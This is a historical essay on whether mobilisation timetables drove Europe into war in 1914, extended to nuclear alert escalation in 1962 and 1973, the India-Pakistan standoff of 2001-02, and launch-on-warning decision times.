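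The Tsar's advisers deliberately made the mobilisation harder to stop. A telephone call had stopped it on the 29th, and on the 30th Sazonov, the foreign minister, suggested that General Yanushkevich stay away from the telephone, presumably so that nobody could reach him with a second change of mind.

The mobilisation system did play a part, because Russia had no proper plan for the partial mobilisation that Nicholas preferred as a compromise. Frantz explains that many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts were due to assemble inside the Warsaw district, which a partial mobilisation would not include, and that those two districts also called up reservists for units elsewhere. But this did not make partial mobilisation impossible. Tarasov points out that Dobrorolsky, in a later version of his memoirs, conceded that the four districts facing Austria-Hungary could have mobilised without delay.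 The disaster would have come only if Russia then had to mobilise everywhere else. The staff hoped that each district would be able to mobilise on its own by the end of 1914, so the problem might have lasted only another five months.

The generals' technical argument therefore depended on a political forecast, because partial mobilisation was a blunder only if Germany was going to fight anyway. Otherwise it was merely awkward. Schuker thinks the Tsar yielded because Sazonov persuaded him that Germany had already made an irreversible choice for war, and Menning also connects the decision with warnings of German preparations. Both explanations are more convincing than one based on railway constraints. They also fit the account of Dobrorolsky, who denied the rumour that Yanushkevich and the war minister, Sukhomlinov, had secretly ignored the Tsar's countermand. He said they obeyed it, complained,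 and got the decision reversed the next day.

### The Kaiser and Moltke

On the afternoon of 1 August, just after Wilhelm had signed the German mobilisation order, a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, his ambassador in London. Lichnowsky mistakenly believed that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering to keep Britain and France neutral if Germany did not attack France. Delighted, Wilhelm called back the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, who was carrying the signed order, and told him that they could now simply march the whole army east.

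Moltke said that the army could not be redirected to the east. In Peter Tsouras's version, in an article for HistoryNet, he replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said that the arrangements had taken a year to work out, and that without them the Kaiser would have a disorganised mob in the east with nothing to eat. Wilhelm answered that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, would have given a different answer.

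Admiral von Müller, who was in the room, recorded a slightly different reply in his diary. In his version, Moltke warned that the army would fall into disarray and lose all chance of winning. Moltke also said that German patrols were already in Luxembourg and that a division from Trier was close behind.

Wilhelm halted the advance into Luxembourg anyway. Moltke protested but, as Schuker observes, had to comply. German ministers then drafted a telegram to London, according to an extract from Barbara Tuchman in Weapons and Warfare. It said that troop movements towards the French border could no longer be altered, and promised that the troops would not cross it before 7 p.m. on 3 August. Tuchman remarks that Germany gave up nothing by promising this, since its plan scheduled no earlier crossing. Wilhelm also sent a telegram to King George V. He cited "technical reasons" for not countermanding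 the mobilisation, but said that if Britain guaranteed French neutrality he would leave France alone and use his troops elsewhere.

Later that night it became clear that Grey had made no such offer, and Wilhelm told Moltke to go ahead as planned.

Moltke's claim that the deployment could not be changed was narrower than people usually suppose. The army could stop short of a frontier on the Kaiser's order. It could also assemble in the west as planned and then go east, as Wilhelm's telegram to George V implied. Moltke objected most strongly to sending it east from the start, and the British reply arrived before anyone had to test whether he was right. Politics decided the outcome, since the German army would at least have had orders to wait if Grey had really made the offer.

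Waiting might not have worked for long. France had decreed its own mobilisation at four that afternoon, and Moltke later wrote that he had tried, without success, to explain that two mobilised armies could not stay at peace across the same border. His argument concerned the danger of stopping alone, which a British guarantee could plausibly have addressed. Liège was a harder problem because the plan depended on surprise there. Halting for one evening did little harm, but a week's delay might have prevented Moltke from capturing the fortress.

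### Could the trains have gone east?

Moltke's remark offended Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway department, when it became public after the war. (Wilhelm Groener took over the department in 1912 and was still running it in August 1914.) Staabs replied in 1925 with a short book, *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"). According to Tuchman, he showed with pages of charts and graphs that, given notice on 1 August, the railways could have had four of the seven western armies on the eastern front by the 15th. Tsouras gives Staabs's estimate as ten days.

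Most people who cite Staabs's book seem to know it through Tuchman. Weapons and Warfare also reproduces a description by an unnamed reader who had gone through the book and was much less impressed. The book has 85 pages and two maps. The first 41 pages cover the history of German war planning since 1871, and the next ten describe what happened in 1914. Staabs then makes his case in about 25 pages, in general terms, without using the details of the eastern deployment plan that the General Staff had once kept. The reader thought the chapter's main purpose was to stop people blaming the railway section for the attack on France.

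A rough calculation shows what Staabs needed to prove. Tsouras says that each corps filled 280 trains. A double line could carry about 60 trains a day, so it would need nearly five days to move one corps and could move three in a fortnight. If each of the four armies had five corps, moving all twenty by 15 August would take seven double lines to the east, running at full capacity from the first day, with enough platforms at the far end to unload the trains. Doing it in ten days would take nearly ten lines. Staabs could still have been right, but to prove it he would have had to name the lines.

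Two facts support the claim that the railways could have carried out the Kaiser's request. He asked at the best possible moment, because on 1 August most reservists were still at home and very few troop trains had left for the frontier. The railway staff was also good at improvising, since its annual exercises included rerouting trains around cut lines and broken bridges. But Moltke had also objected that the men would arrive without arrangements for supply. Even a perfect railway schedule would not have solved that problem, and a railway department could not have made those arrangements alone.

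Tuchman thought the change was possible for a simpler reason. The General Staff had kept an alternative plan for sending the trains east, and had revised it every year until 1913. In her account, Moltke had a usable plan and lacked the nerve to use it. She leaves out that the staff dropped the eastern plan in April 1913, as Moltke's biographer Annika Mombauer records. Schuker likewise says that Germany had no alternative deployment after 1912. Planners revised these schedules annually because troop numbers, weapons and supply arrangements kept changing. By August 1914 the old plan was sixteen months out of date, and the army had grown since it was last revised.

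So Moltke was probably right that nobody could send the whole army east in good order that week, but this was because his own staff had stopped updating the plan for doing so. The railways could have supported either plan. Keeping the eastern plan up to date would have taken some officers a few months' work every year, and Germany's leaders dropped it because they expected to fight France whatever happened. Premise 1 of Taylor's argument, that governments had one detailed plan and could not improvise another, holds for Germany on 1 August 1914 but not two years earlier.

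Tuchman also cites the politician Matthias Erzberger, who said that Moltke admitted to him within six months that attacking France first had been a mistake. Even if Erzberger remembered correctly, the admission does not show whether Moltke could have changed the plan in an evening.

### Did the soldiers overwhelm the politicians?

Both monarchs could stop their armies, but governments may still have been close to a settlement when mobilisation overtook them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined this subtler version of the argument in his essay for the 2017 forum. He noted that claims of this kind have always been attractive because they free political leaders in every country from blame.

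Trachtenberg's first objection is that the leaders knew the other side might react to their preparations. When Russian ministers approved preparatory measures on 24 and 25 July, they tried to keep them secret, and Trachtenberg reasons that they would not have needed secrecy if they had thought the measures harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 30 July 1914 France advised Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace, while continuing them.

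Trachtenberg also objects that for most of July there was very little diplomacy to overwhelm. He finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement, particularly to how Austria-Hungary could get satisfaction from Serbia without destroying Serbian independence. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria, but at about the same time he cabled his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure to be more moderate.

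Serious efforts began only on 29 July. When the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, learned that day that Russia had ordered partial mobilisation, he stopped hoping that the Russians were bluffing. At 3 a.m. on the 30th he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, saying that Germany would not let Vienna drag it into a world conflagration. Grey warned Berlin on the 29th that Britain would probably fight, and offered to secure satisfaction for Austria if Germany accepted mediation. Two days later he went further, saying that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences". By then Russia's general mobilisation was public. The historian Luigi Albertini regretted that Grey had not spoken that way six or seven days sooner.

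Trachtenberg calls the argument that general mobilisation cut these talks short "largely correct", but he adds that the talks took place only because war had become a real danger. If Russia had made no military preparations, Bethmann would probably have gone on assuming that it was bluffing, and would have had no reason to send his telegram at three in the morning. Such preparations could convince a nervous opponent either that he must compromise or that his enemy was so hostile that he had better fight now. Bethmann felt both pressures on the night of 29 July. Trachtenberg thinks it is easy to imagine the pressure to compromise prevailing if the Russians had moved a little more slowly and the British a little faster.

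This account fits the partial mobilisation better than the general one. The partial mobilisation was public, and it changed Bethmann's mind. Sazonov hoped to keep the general mobilisation quiet, so he can hardly have meant it to push anyone to negotiate. By the afternoon of 30 July, Russia's leaders had largely stopped bargaining and were preparing to fight. The general mobilisation was a political choice, but the argument that talks need danger does little to excuse it.

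The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, agrees with Trachtenberg that no timetable forced anyone into war. He calls that idea a myth. Governments were still negotiating in the last days of July and could have reached an agreement. He disagrees about why they failed, and argues that we need to know how each government ranked the possible outcomes. On his reading of Trachtenberg, Germany's order of preference, from best to worst, was:

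local war in the Balkans > negotiated peace > status quo > continental war with Austria's help > continental war without it

Copeland puts it differently:

continental war with Austria's help > local war > negotiated peace > status quo > continental war without it

If the first ranking is right, Germany was playing what game theorists call chicken, in which each side threatens a war that neither wants. Better ways to halt mobilisation, or more time, might then have saved the peace. If the second ranking is right, Germany wanted war, provided that it had allies and could blame Russia, a position game theorists call deadlock. A slower mobilisation would then have given Berlin more time to arrange a war on those terms.

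Copeland's evidence includes Germany's puzzling decision to declare war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight Russia in earnest. Bethmann and Moltke kept the decision from the other generals. Copeland thinks they declared war then to prevent Austria-Hungary and Russia from making peace at the last minute. He also cites two remarks. A German official reportedly let slip that his government's only fear was that Russia would back down, and the last thing Müller heard Moltke say about the Kaiser's new plan was that all they needed now was for Russia to back off too.

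The declaration of war is the strongest evidence here. The official's remark reached us through a neutral diplomat and then the memoirs of the British ambassador in Petersburg, so it is third-hand. Moltke's original words, *jetzt fehlte nur noch*, are what an exasperated German says when one more thing is about to go wrong. They show that he would have found a Russian climbdown unwelcome that evening, but perhaps only because the Kaiser had just disrupted his only plan. Bethmann's 3 a.m. telegram is also a problem for Copeland, who has to treat it as part of an effort to shift the blame. It may have been, but Bethmann could have looked peaceful without threatening to abandon his only reliable ally.

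Schuker is close to Copeland in blaming Germany, and argues even more firmly that civilians made the final decisions in every capital. In his view, neither Moltke nor Admiral von Tirpitz could have overridden the German government, however often Moltke had agitated for war. He accepts that transport later ruined the German plan, because roads and railways in Belgium and northern France could support only 22 of the 33 corps that the right wing needed. This physical limit had not stopped the Kaiser from going to war, but it halted the German army about a month later.

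Dobrorolsky's best-known remark contradicts all three. He wrote that once Russian ministers had met on 24 July, "the war was already a decided thing", and the telegrams that followed were only the staging for a historical drama. If he was right, both attempts to stop the armies were only for show. The historian Sean McMeekin uses the line as part of his case for blaming Russia for the war. Christopher Clark quotes it more cautiously in *The Sleepwalkers*, since he thinks diplomacy still had a chance.

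Neither quoted Dobrorolsky exactly. Tarasov points out that English-speaking historians usually take the sentence from the French or German translation, so it has been translated twice. "A decided thing" suggests that somebody in Petersburg had decided on war. The Russian is impersonal and rather fatalistic. It is closer to saying that the war was by then a foregone conclusion, and in context it might even mean that Germany had settled the matter. Tarasov also suspects hindsight, because Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the one officer who had seen from the start that war with Germany was coming.

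Dobrorolsky did not consistently believe that war had become certain on 24 July. Trachtenberg notes in a footnote that Dobrorolsky wrote in the same memoir that war could have been avoided in 1914 if different men had been running the Russian army, and named two from an earlier generation, Milyutin and Obruchev. On the evening of 29 July, he was so upset by the Tsar's countermand that he could not hide it from his chief, which suggests he thought it still mattered which telegram he sent.

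### The winter of 1912–13

The best test of whether one mobilisation must set off another comes from a crisis twenty months earlier. In late 1912, during the First Balkan War, Austria-Hungary secretly mobilised its three army corps in Galicia, the province bordering Russia, then added battalions and cavalry squadrons from the interior until the three corps had the strength of five. Menning's reconstruction shows that the Russians knew a great deal about this because they had a spy in the Austro-Hungarian army, Agent No. 25. He was probably Colonel Alfred Redl, a former chief of counter-intelligence.

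Four under-strength Russian corps covered the frontier opposite Galicia. In the autumn the Tsar had kept the oldest class of conscripts past the end of their service, adding about 10,000 men to each corps, but the corps were still far weaker than the Austrians. In December, Austria's next reinforcements could also reach the frontier one to two weeks sooner than Russia's. General Kliuev, chief of staff in Warsaw, reported that two of the armies in Russia's war plan could not assemble in his district while the Austrians were there. If war came, Russia would have to retreat, abandon ten Polish provinces, and break its promise to attack Germany within about fifteen days of mobilising.

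These were better reasons to mobilise immediately than most of those the generals had in July 1914, and some ministers wanted to act. According to Vladimir Kokovtsov, then prime minister, Sukhomlinov argued that war was unavoidable and that Russia would profit by starting it soon. Nicholas waited. Agent No. 25 had reported that Vienna was divided and would send Serbia an ultimatum on 15 December if it chose war. No ultimatum came that day. On 24 December the Tsar moved some cavalry forward, extended the conscripts' service again, and accepted that he would pull his troops back if Austria-Hungary attacked. Diplomats were already at work in London, and the crisis was over by March.

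Germany did not mobilise either, and told its ally to hold back. On 10 February Bethmann wrote to the Austrian foreign minister that a forcible solution would be "an error of incalculable magnitude". Moltke wrote to his Austrian counterpart the same day. He did not object to war in principle, but thought Germany should wait until it could blame the Slavs for it.

This episode weakens premise 2, that each side's plan triggers the other's, at least in its strong form. The Russians knew that a neighbour had mobilised against them and that delay might do them serious harm, yet they did not mobilise in response. The episode supports premise 3, that delay is dangerous, since Kliuev's retreat would have been a disaster. But the Tsar judged that war was not imminent and accepted the risk, so the danger of waiting did not by itself force him to mobilise.

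On Menning's evidence, Russia kept conscripts on and moved some cavalry during this crisis but never ordered mobilisation, and Austria's build-up was covert and limited. Copeland therefore goes too far in calling it the closest parallel to July 1914, with both Austria-Hungary and Russia mobilised along their border. The peaceful ending shows that governments could leave a chain of mobilisations unfinished, but since nobody had started a general mobilisation, it does not show that they could reverse one once millions of men were on the move.

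Copeland also argues that Germany restrained Austria in 1913, before encouraging it in 1914, because Germany had not yet finished enlarging its army or widening the Kiel Canal for its battleships. That may well be right, but Germany's mobilisation options had also changed. The 1913 crisis ended in March, and the General Staff dropped its eastern deployment plan in April, so Germany could in principle have mobilised against Russia alone during that crisis but not in 1914. Nobody has shown that this affected Bethmann's policy in early July 1914, but it makes the two crises harder to compare than Copeland suggests.

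The crisis of 1912 also influenced Russia's behaviour in 1914. One result was the "Period Preparatory to War", the scheme of early measures that Russia began on 26 July 1914. Menning denies that it was a secret mobilisation, since it involved no mass call-up and no large troop movements towards the frontier. Russian intelligence officers had also learned from 1912 that the three Austro-Hungarian corps in Galicia would probably mobilise in secret, whatever Vienna announced. Agent No. 25 had told them that Austria-Hungary would need at most seven corps to defeat Serbia.

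On 28 July the Russians counted thirteen mobilised Austro-Hungarian corps in their reports, including the three in Galicia. That was more than three-quarters of the Austro-Hungarian army and far more than a war with Serbia required, so they inferred that Vienna was preparing for a larger war. The same evening Yanushkevich issued his warning of general mobilisation. In his memorandum to Bethmann the next day, Moltke wrote that Austria-Hungary had mobilised eight corps.

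## Nuclear alerts as a second mobilisation race: 1962 and 1973

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, wrote about 1914 in *Arms and Influence* (1966) because he was worried about bombers and missiles. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reproduces long excerpts. Schelling thought the mobilisations had been hard to stop and, worse, dangerous to stop, because a country got ready for war by taking the same steps it would take to start one. He accepted the Russian generals' claim, probably too strong, that a partial mobilisation would have ruled out a full one. But his argument is mainly about incentives, and it applies to any force that becomes weaker by standing down.

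### Making it safe to wait

Bombers were Schelling's clearest example. When a warning arrives, they take off so that the enemy cannot destroy them on the runway. They head for their targets, because circling would waste fuel if the warning were real. Under the rule known as positive control, they turn back unless they receive a further order to attack. But they land short of fuel, with tired crews, and no longer in the planned sequence. For some hours the country is less ready to fight than if they had never left. A president who lets them return has to accept this temporary weakness, and Schelling worried that the procedure might "coerce decisions".

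He found the same problem in missiles that crews could not keep fuelled indefinitely, and even in civil defence. A government that sends families to shelters before a war may find after two or three weeks that they cannot bear it any longer, and it must then either send them home or go to war.

A simple inequality captures the danger. Let *F* be the damage a country expects from a war in which it strikes first, *S* the damage if the enemy strikes first, and *p* the probability that the enemy is about to attack. Striking costs *F* for certain, while waiting costs *S* with probability *p*. Leaders who care only about damage to their own country will strike when

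*p* > *F*/*S*

If both sides keep their bombers on a few unprotected airfields, whoever strikes first destroys most of the other's force. To use invented figures, striking first might cut the damage a country suffers from 100 to 40, so its leaders would strike once they thought an attack more than 40 per cent likely. If both sides keep their missiles in undetectable submarines, a first strike might cut the damage only from 100 to 95, and leaders would wait unless they were almost certain of an attack. A false alarm that raised their estimate of the chance of attack from 10 to 50 per cent would start a war in the first case but not in the second. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, so a country that can safely wait gives its enemy less reason to panic.

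Schelling concluded that governments should care less about how many weapons they had than about how many would survive a surprise attack. They could avoid losing their weapons by detecting an attack early enough to launch them, or by hardening, hiding and moving them. Both methods deter, but only protecting the weapons gives leaders time to check a doubtful warning. If both sides protected their weapons, he thought, each could follow the rule "When in doubt, wait".

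He admitted some drawbacks. A force large enough to survive an attack contains more weapons that might go off by accident. Safe forces are also less useful for making threats, since a show of readiness impresses an enemy only if it is risky. And a little instability might make governments more careful, just as people sit more still in a canoe than in a rowing boat.

### Bracken's ratchet

By the time the American political scientist Paul Bracken published *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* in 1983, both superpowers had submarines and hardened silos. Bracken was worried about something that better silos would not fix. Each side had built a vast warning system and connected it closely to its weapons, and each system watched the other. As Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, explains, this could turn two sets of precautions into a single process:

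1. During a crisis, one side raises its alert level as a precaution, for instance by dispersing its bombers.
2. The other side's satellites and listening posts detect the move almost immediately.
3. Its commanders cannot tell whether the bombers are hiding or preparing to attack, so they take precautions of their own.
4. The first side detects those precautions and raises its alert again.
5. Each increase removes some of the checks that catch mistakes in peacetime, while more reports pour into headquarters.
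6. Eventually leaders stop choosing between war and peace, and think they are choosing between striking first and striking second.

Bracken compared such alerts to ratchets, which turn in only one direction. Each step is inadvertent escalation, because nobody means it as an attack. Like Bracken, General William Odom, a military adviser in the Carter White House, saw a parallel with 1914. The New York Review of Books reported that he told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that the more he thought about how American forces were organised, "the more it reminded me of 1914".

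Bracken's example of step 5 comes from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez and Hungarian crises. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Each report alone might have caused little concern, but together they looked like a pattern, and General Andrew Goodpaster at the White House reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's plan for all-out nuclear strikes.

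Bracken's example of two forces reacting to each other gives his theory weaker support. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft, the Soviets apparently noticed, and the submarines soon withdrew. Steps 1 to 3 happened, and then both sides backed down. Bracken would reply that this was peacetime, and that the ratchet operates only above some threshold of alert. He may be right, but he does not say where the threshold is, which makes the theory hard to test without the crisis he feared.

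His history is also shaky. He calls the mobilisations of 1914 an "unstoppable chain reaction", although the Tsar and the Kaiser each stopped one for some hours. The nuclear argument can be made without the comparison, because satellites and standing procedures could shorten the time a leader has to intervene.

### October 1962

In 1959 the Pentagon created DEFCON ("defence condition"), a scale of alert levels on which lower numbers mean greater readiness. In 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, and American forces went to DEFCON 3. At 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the blockade began, General Power moved his Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, to DEFCON 2, one step short of nuclear war. Sherwin (2020) gives that time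 in *Gambling with armageddon*, but some accounts put the move two days earlier.

Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready. Only 65 of the bombers, fewer than one in twenty, were in the air at a time. As crews landed, others replaced them, so the force never had to come down all at once. This largely avoided Schelling's bomber problem. SAC remained on high alert until it stood down on 24 November, nearly four weeks after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

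The Soviet Union did not match the American alert. Schelling thought Moscow had apparently avoided drastic measures, perhaps deliberately. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, write that the Soviets raised their alert levels, but not as high as the Americans did.

Soviet leaders may have had little choice about whether to match the American alert. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that early Soviet missiles stood on duty without warheads, which a special directorate of the defence ministry kept in storage. Soviet bombers did not practise airborne or ground alert. To copy SAC, Moscow would have had to take its warheads out of storage and fit them during the crisis. Ships were an exception because their crews had custody of the weapons on board, and the four Soviet submarines sent towards Cuba each carried a nuclear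 torpedo. Soviet restraint in October 1962 was therefore partly the result of a slow system, and it meant that only one side was driving Bracken's ratchet.

Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which depicts leaders dragged into war by military schedules. In *Thirteen Days*, his brother Robert recalled him saying that he would not give anyone cause to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*. Tuchman's reading of 1914 has since lost favour among historians, but *The Great War*, an essay in the foreign-policy magazine The National Interest, argues that her interpretation was valuable in the Cuban crisis "however mistaken" it was.

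It is hard to say how much reading Tuchman helped Kennedy. The best evidence is his restraint on 27 October, when a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the air force would respond to such an attack by striking the missile site, but Kennedy held the strike back. Tuchman may have influenced him, though any cautious president might have done the same. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* is also flattering, and the historian Sheldon Stern has shown that it often differs from the White House tapes.

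Still, the story is plausible. It suggests that a president who believes before a crisis that military systems cannot be stopped once started will be slower to start them, so the belief is not always harmful.

### The accidents of 1962

Even a careful president cannot supervise thousands of people handling weapons in a hurry. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used military records to test Perrow's theory of accidents against the more hopeful view that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology safely. He found many more problems in the Cuban crisis than the official story suggested.

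Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert and believed that war had begun. Someone at Volk Field telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop the aircraft.

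These planes were short-range fighters with nuclear air-to-air weapons, so they could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The immediate danger was that they would shoot at an American bomber. The last safeguard before take-off was a man in a car, although the accident was still several steps from a nuclear war.

On 27 October, the day of Anderson's death, Captain Charles Maultsby flew another U-2 to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights prevented him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles, which their pilots were physically able to fire on their own. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the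 U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

Nobody had thought to cancel Maultsby's flight, which had not been ordered as part of the alert. The incident ended because he found his way out with help over the radio, the Soviet fighters could not reach his altitude, and the two groups of fighters never met. The Soviets also chose not to treat one lost aircraft as the start of an attack. Burr notes that SAC's own history of the crisis omits the episode.

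Two more cases show how routine activity carried on through the crisis. On 26 October the air force launched a missile from California on a scheduled test, although it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. The Soviet Union could have detected such a launch in later years, but probably not in 1962, because it only began its large programme of early-warning radars in the late 1960s. The other case began on 23 August, when a nuclear-armed B-52 made a navigational error and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation lists this among eleven mishaps connected with the crisis. Sagan reports that SAC decided to move the route somewhere less provocative but had not issued the orders by October, so its bombers flew the old route throughout the crisis.

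### October 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the United States and the Soviet Union supplied opposite sides. Washington learned in the first days of the war that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. On 24 October, with an Egyptian army trapped despite a ceasefire, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops unilaterally to enforce the ceasefire.

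That night the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, ordered DEFCON 3. The government also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division, moved aircraft carriers and called B-52s home from Guam. President Nixon took no part in the decision. Burr and Kimball say that he was drunk and that Brezhnev was bluffing. Declassified CIA briefings suggest another motive. According to JTA, a news agency, American intelligence suspected that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt.

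The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that 99.5 per cent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert. Raising the alert changed little for most of these missiles, which by 1973 used solid fuel and stood ready all year round. Kissinger had expected the alert to stay secret from the public, but Burr (2009) describes how word spread from military bases to reporters, who were soon explaining the DEFCON scale to their readers.

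The Soviet leadership faced the choice in Bracken's third step. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings during the war, recalled in a memoir that the defence minister and the head of the KGB wanted to mobilise in response to the American alert. Brezhnev suggested not responding at all and giving Nixon time to calm down, and his colleagues agreed. Israelyan published this more than twenty years later, but it fits what Moscow did. The superpowers accepted a United Nations force that excluded their own troops, and the Pentagon relaxed the alert in stages over the following days.

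Israel may also have raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yom Kippur War* (2022) states that Prime Minister Golda Meir ordered this three days into the war, though historians dispute what she authorised.

### India and Pakistan, 2001–02

A later crisis between India and Pakistan shows what happens when both sides mobilise fully, which neither superpower crisis does. Both countries mobilised conventional armies, three years after testing nuclear weapons. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on 13 December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent roughly half a million troops towards the border. Pakistan mobilised in reply, and about a million soldiers faced each other.

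India's armoured corps needed about three weeks to get into position. By then, foreign governments were pressing both sides to hold back, and on 12 January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, promised to act against the militants. India kept its army in position. In May gunmen killed more than thirty people at Kaluchak, many of them soldiers' relatives, and India again came close to attacking. American envoys obtained further assurances from Musharraf, and in October India announced it would withdraw its troops from the border. The mobilisation had lasted ten months, and several hundred Indian soldiers had died, many in mine accidents.

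This case is better evidence against Taylor's conclusion than anything from the Cold War. Each side's mobilisation triggered the other's, as premise 2 predicts, but leaders still kept control. India's use of a standing army helped, because it could wait without closing its factories. Schelling had pointed out that Israel could not stay mobilised for long, since its reservists were most of its labour force. India also had little to gain by hurrying once it had lost surprise.

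Many Indian officers thought instead that the slow deployment had given diplomats time to prevent an attack. In 2004 the army announced Cold Start, a doctrine for limited strikes within days of an order. If Cold Start works as intended, the next crisis will have less of the delay that helped keep the peace in this one.

### Safer than the trains, or lucky?

There is a good case that nuclear alerts are safer than the war plans of 1914. Germany's plan led straight from mobilisation to the attack on Liège, whereas Strategic Air Command (SAC) could stay at DEFCON 2 for a month and needed another order to go further. In that respect an alert is more like the French mobilisation.

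Moscow's behaviour also counts against automatic escalation. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the alert of American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviets into helping him over Vietnam. Sagan and Suri investigate the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*. SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible because relations were calm at the time. If so, Soviet leaders were judging American intentions by the political situation as well as by bomber movements.

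But the sample is tiny. Smithsonian Magazine counts only four known worldwide increases in DEFCON, in May 1960 (very briefly), in 1962, in 1973 and on 11 September 2001. Only 1962 and 1973 look much like the crisis Bracken described. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of war, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance that both ended peacefully.

The sample grows if we include lesser alerts, which the United States ordered almost routinely between 1948 and the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021). If each of a dozen alerts carried a one-in-three risk of war, all twelve would end peacefully less than 1 per cent of the time, so ordinary alerts must be much safer than that. But we can learn little from them about more dangerous ones, because most were one-sided, and in the 1950s the Soviet Union could do little damage to the United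 States in return.

Luck mattered most in the accidents. The telephone line to Duluth worked, and Maultsby's fuel lasted long enough to get him out of Soviet airspace. But none of these incidents would have led to war without several further mistakes, each of which would have given somebody another chance to stop. The peaceful record supports the first reading for alerts that one side raises and the other declines to match. It is not evidence for that reading when two nuclear forces are both at DEFCON 2 or its equivalent, with modern sensors trained on each other, because no crisis has yet produced that situation.

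## Launch on warning: minutes to decide, and no recall

Kennedy could keep his bombers on alert for a month while he made up his mind, but a president who learns that Russian missiles are in flight has much less time. American land-based missiles stand in silos whose positions Russia knows, and a warhead can destroy one before it leaves. Launch on warning means firing them when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. (Officials also call it launch under attack, and during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically.)

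### The time budget

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, by former missile launch officer Blair (2019), sets out the American procedure minute by minute. Blair assumes that Russia fires land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Satellites detect the exhaust plumes, and warning teams report how confident they are | 4 |
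| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect his advisers | 5 |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs him on the threat and his options | 1 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 7 |
| 17–18 | He gives his order and proves his identity with a code | 1 |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and transmits the launch order | 2 |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals | 2 |
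| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos | 5 |

The steps take 27 minutes, or 20 without the president's deliberation. If the first warheads land between minute 27 and minute 30, he has seven to ten minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also estimates less than ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best, after officers have assessed whether the alarm is false.

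Even those seven minutes may be less useful than they seem. Ground radars first detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, so the president starts deliberating with satellite evidence alone and gets the independent radar check partway through. Senior advisers and commanders are supposed to join the call, but Blair notes that some have failed to join in time, in exercises and in real situations. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

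A missile from a submarine close offshore might arrive in 12 minutes. The fixed steps alone would take eight minutes longer than that, so no president could launch the silo missiles before it landed, however quickly he decided. Russian leaders face the same problem, because land-based missiles take about as long to fly in either direction and American submarines can fire from much closer. They therefore have to shorten the other steps or arrange for retaliation to go ahead without their involvement, which was one reason for building the semi-automatic system called Perimeter.

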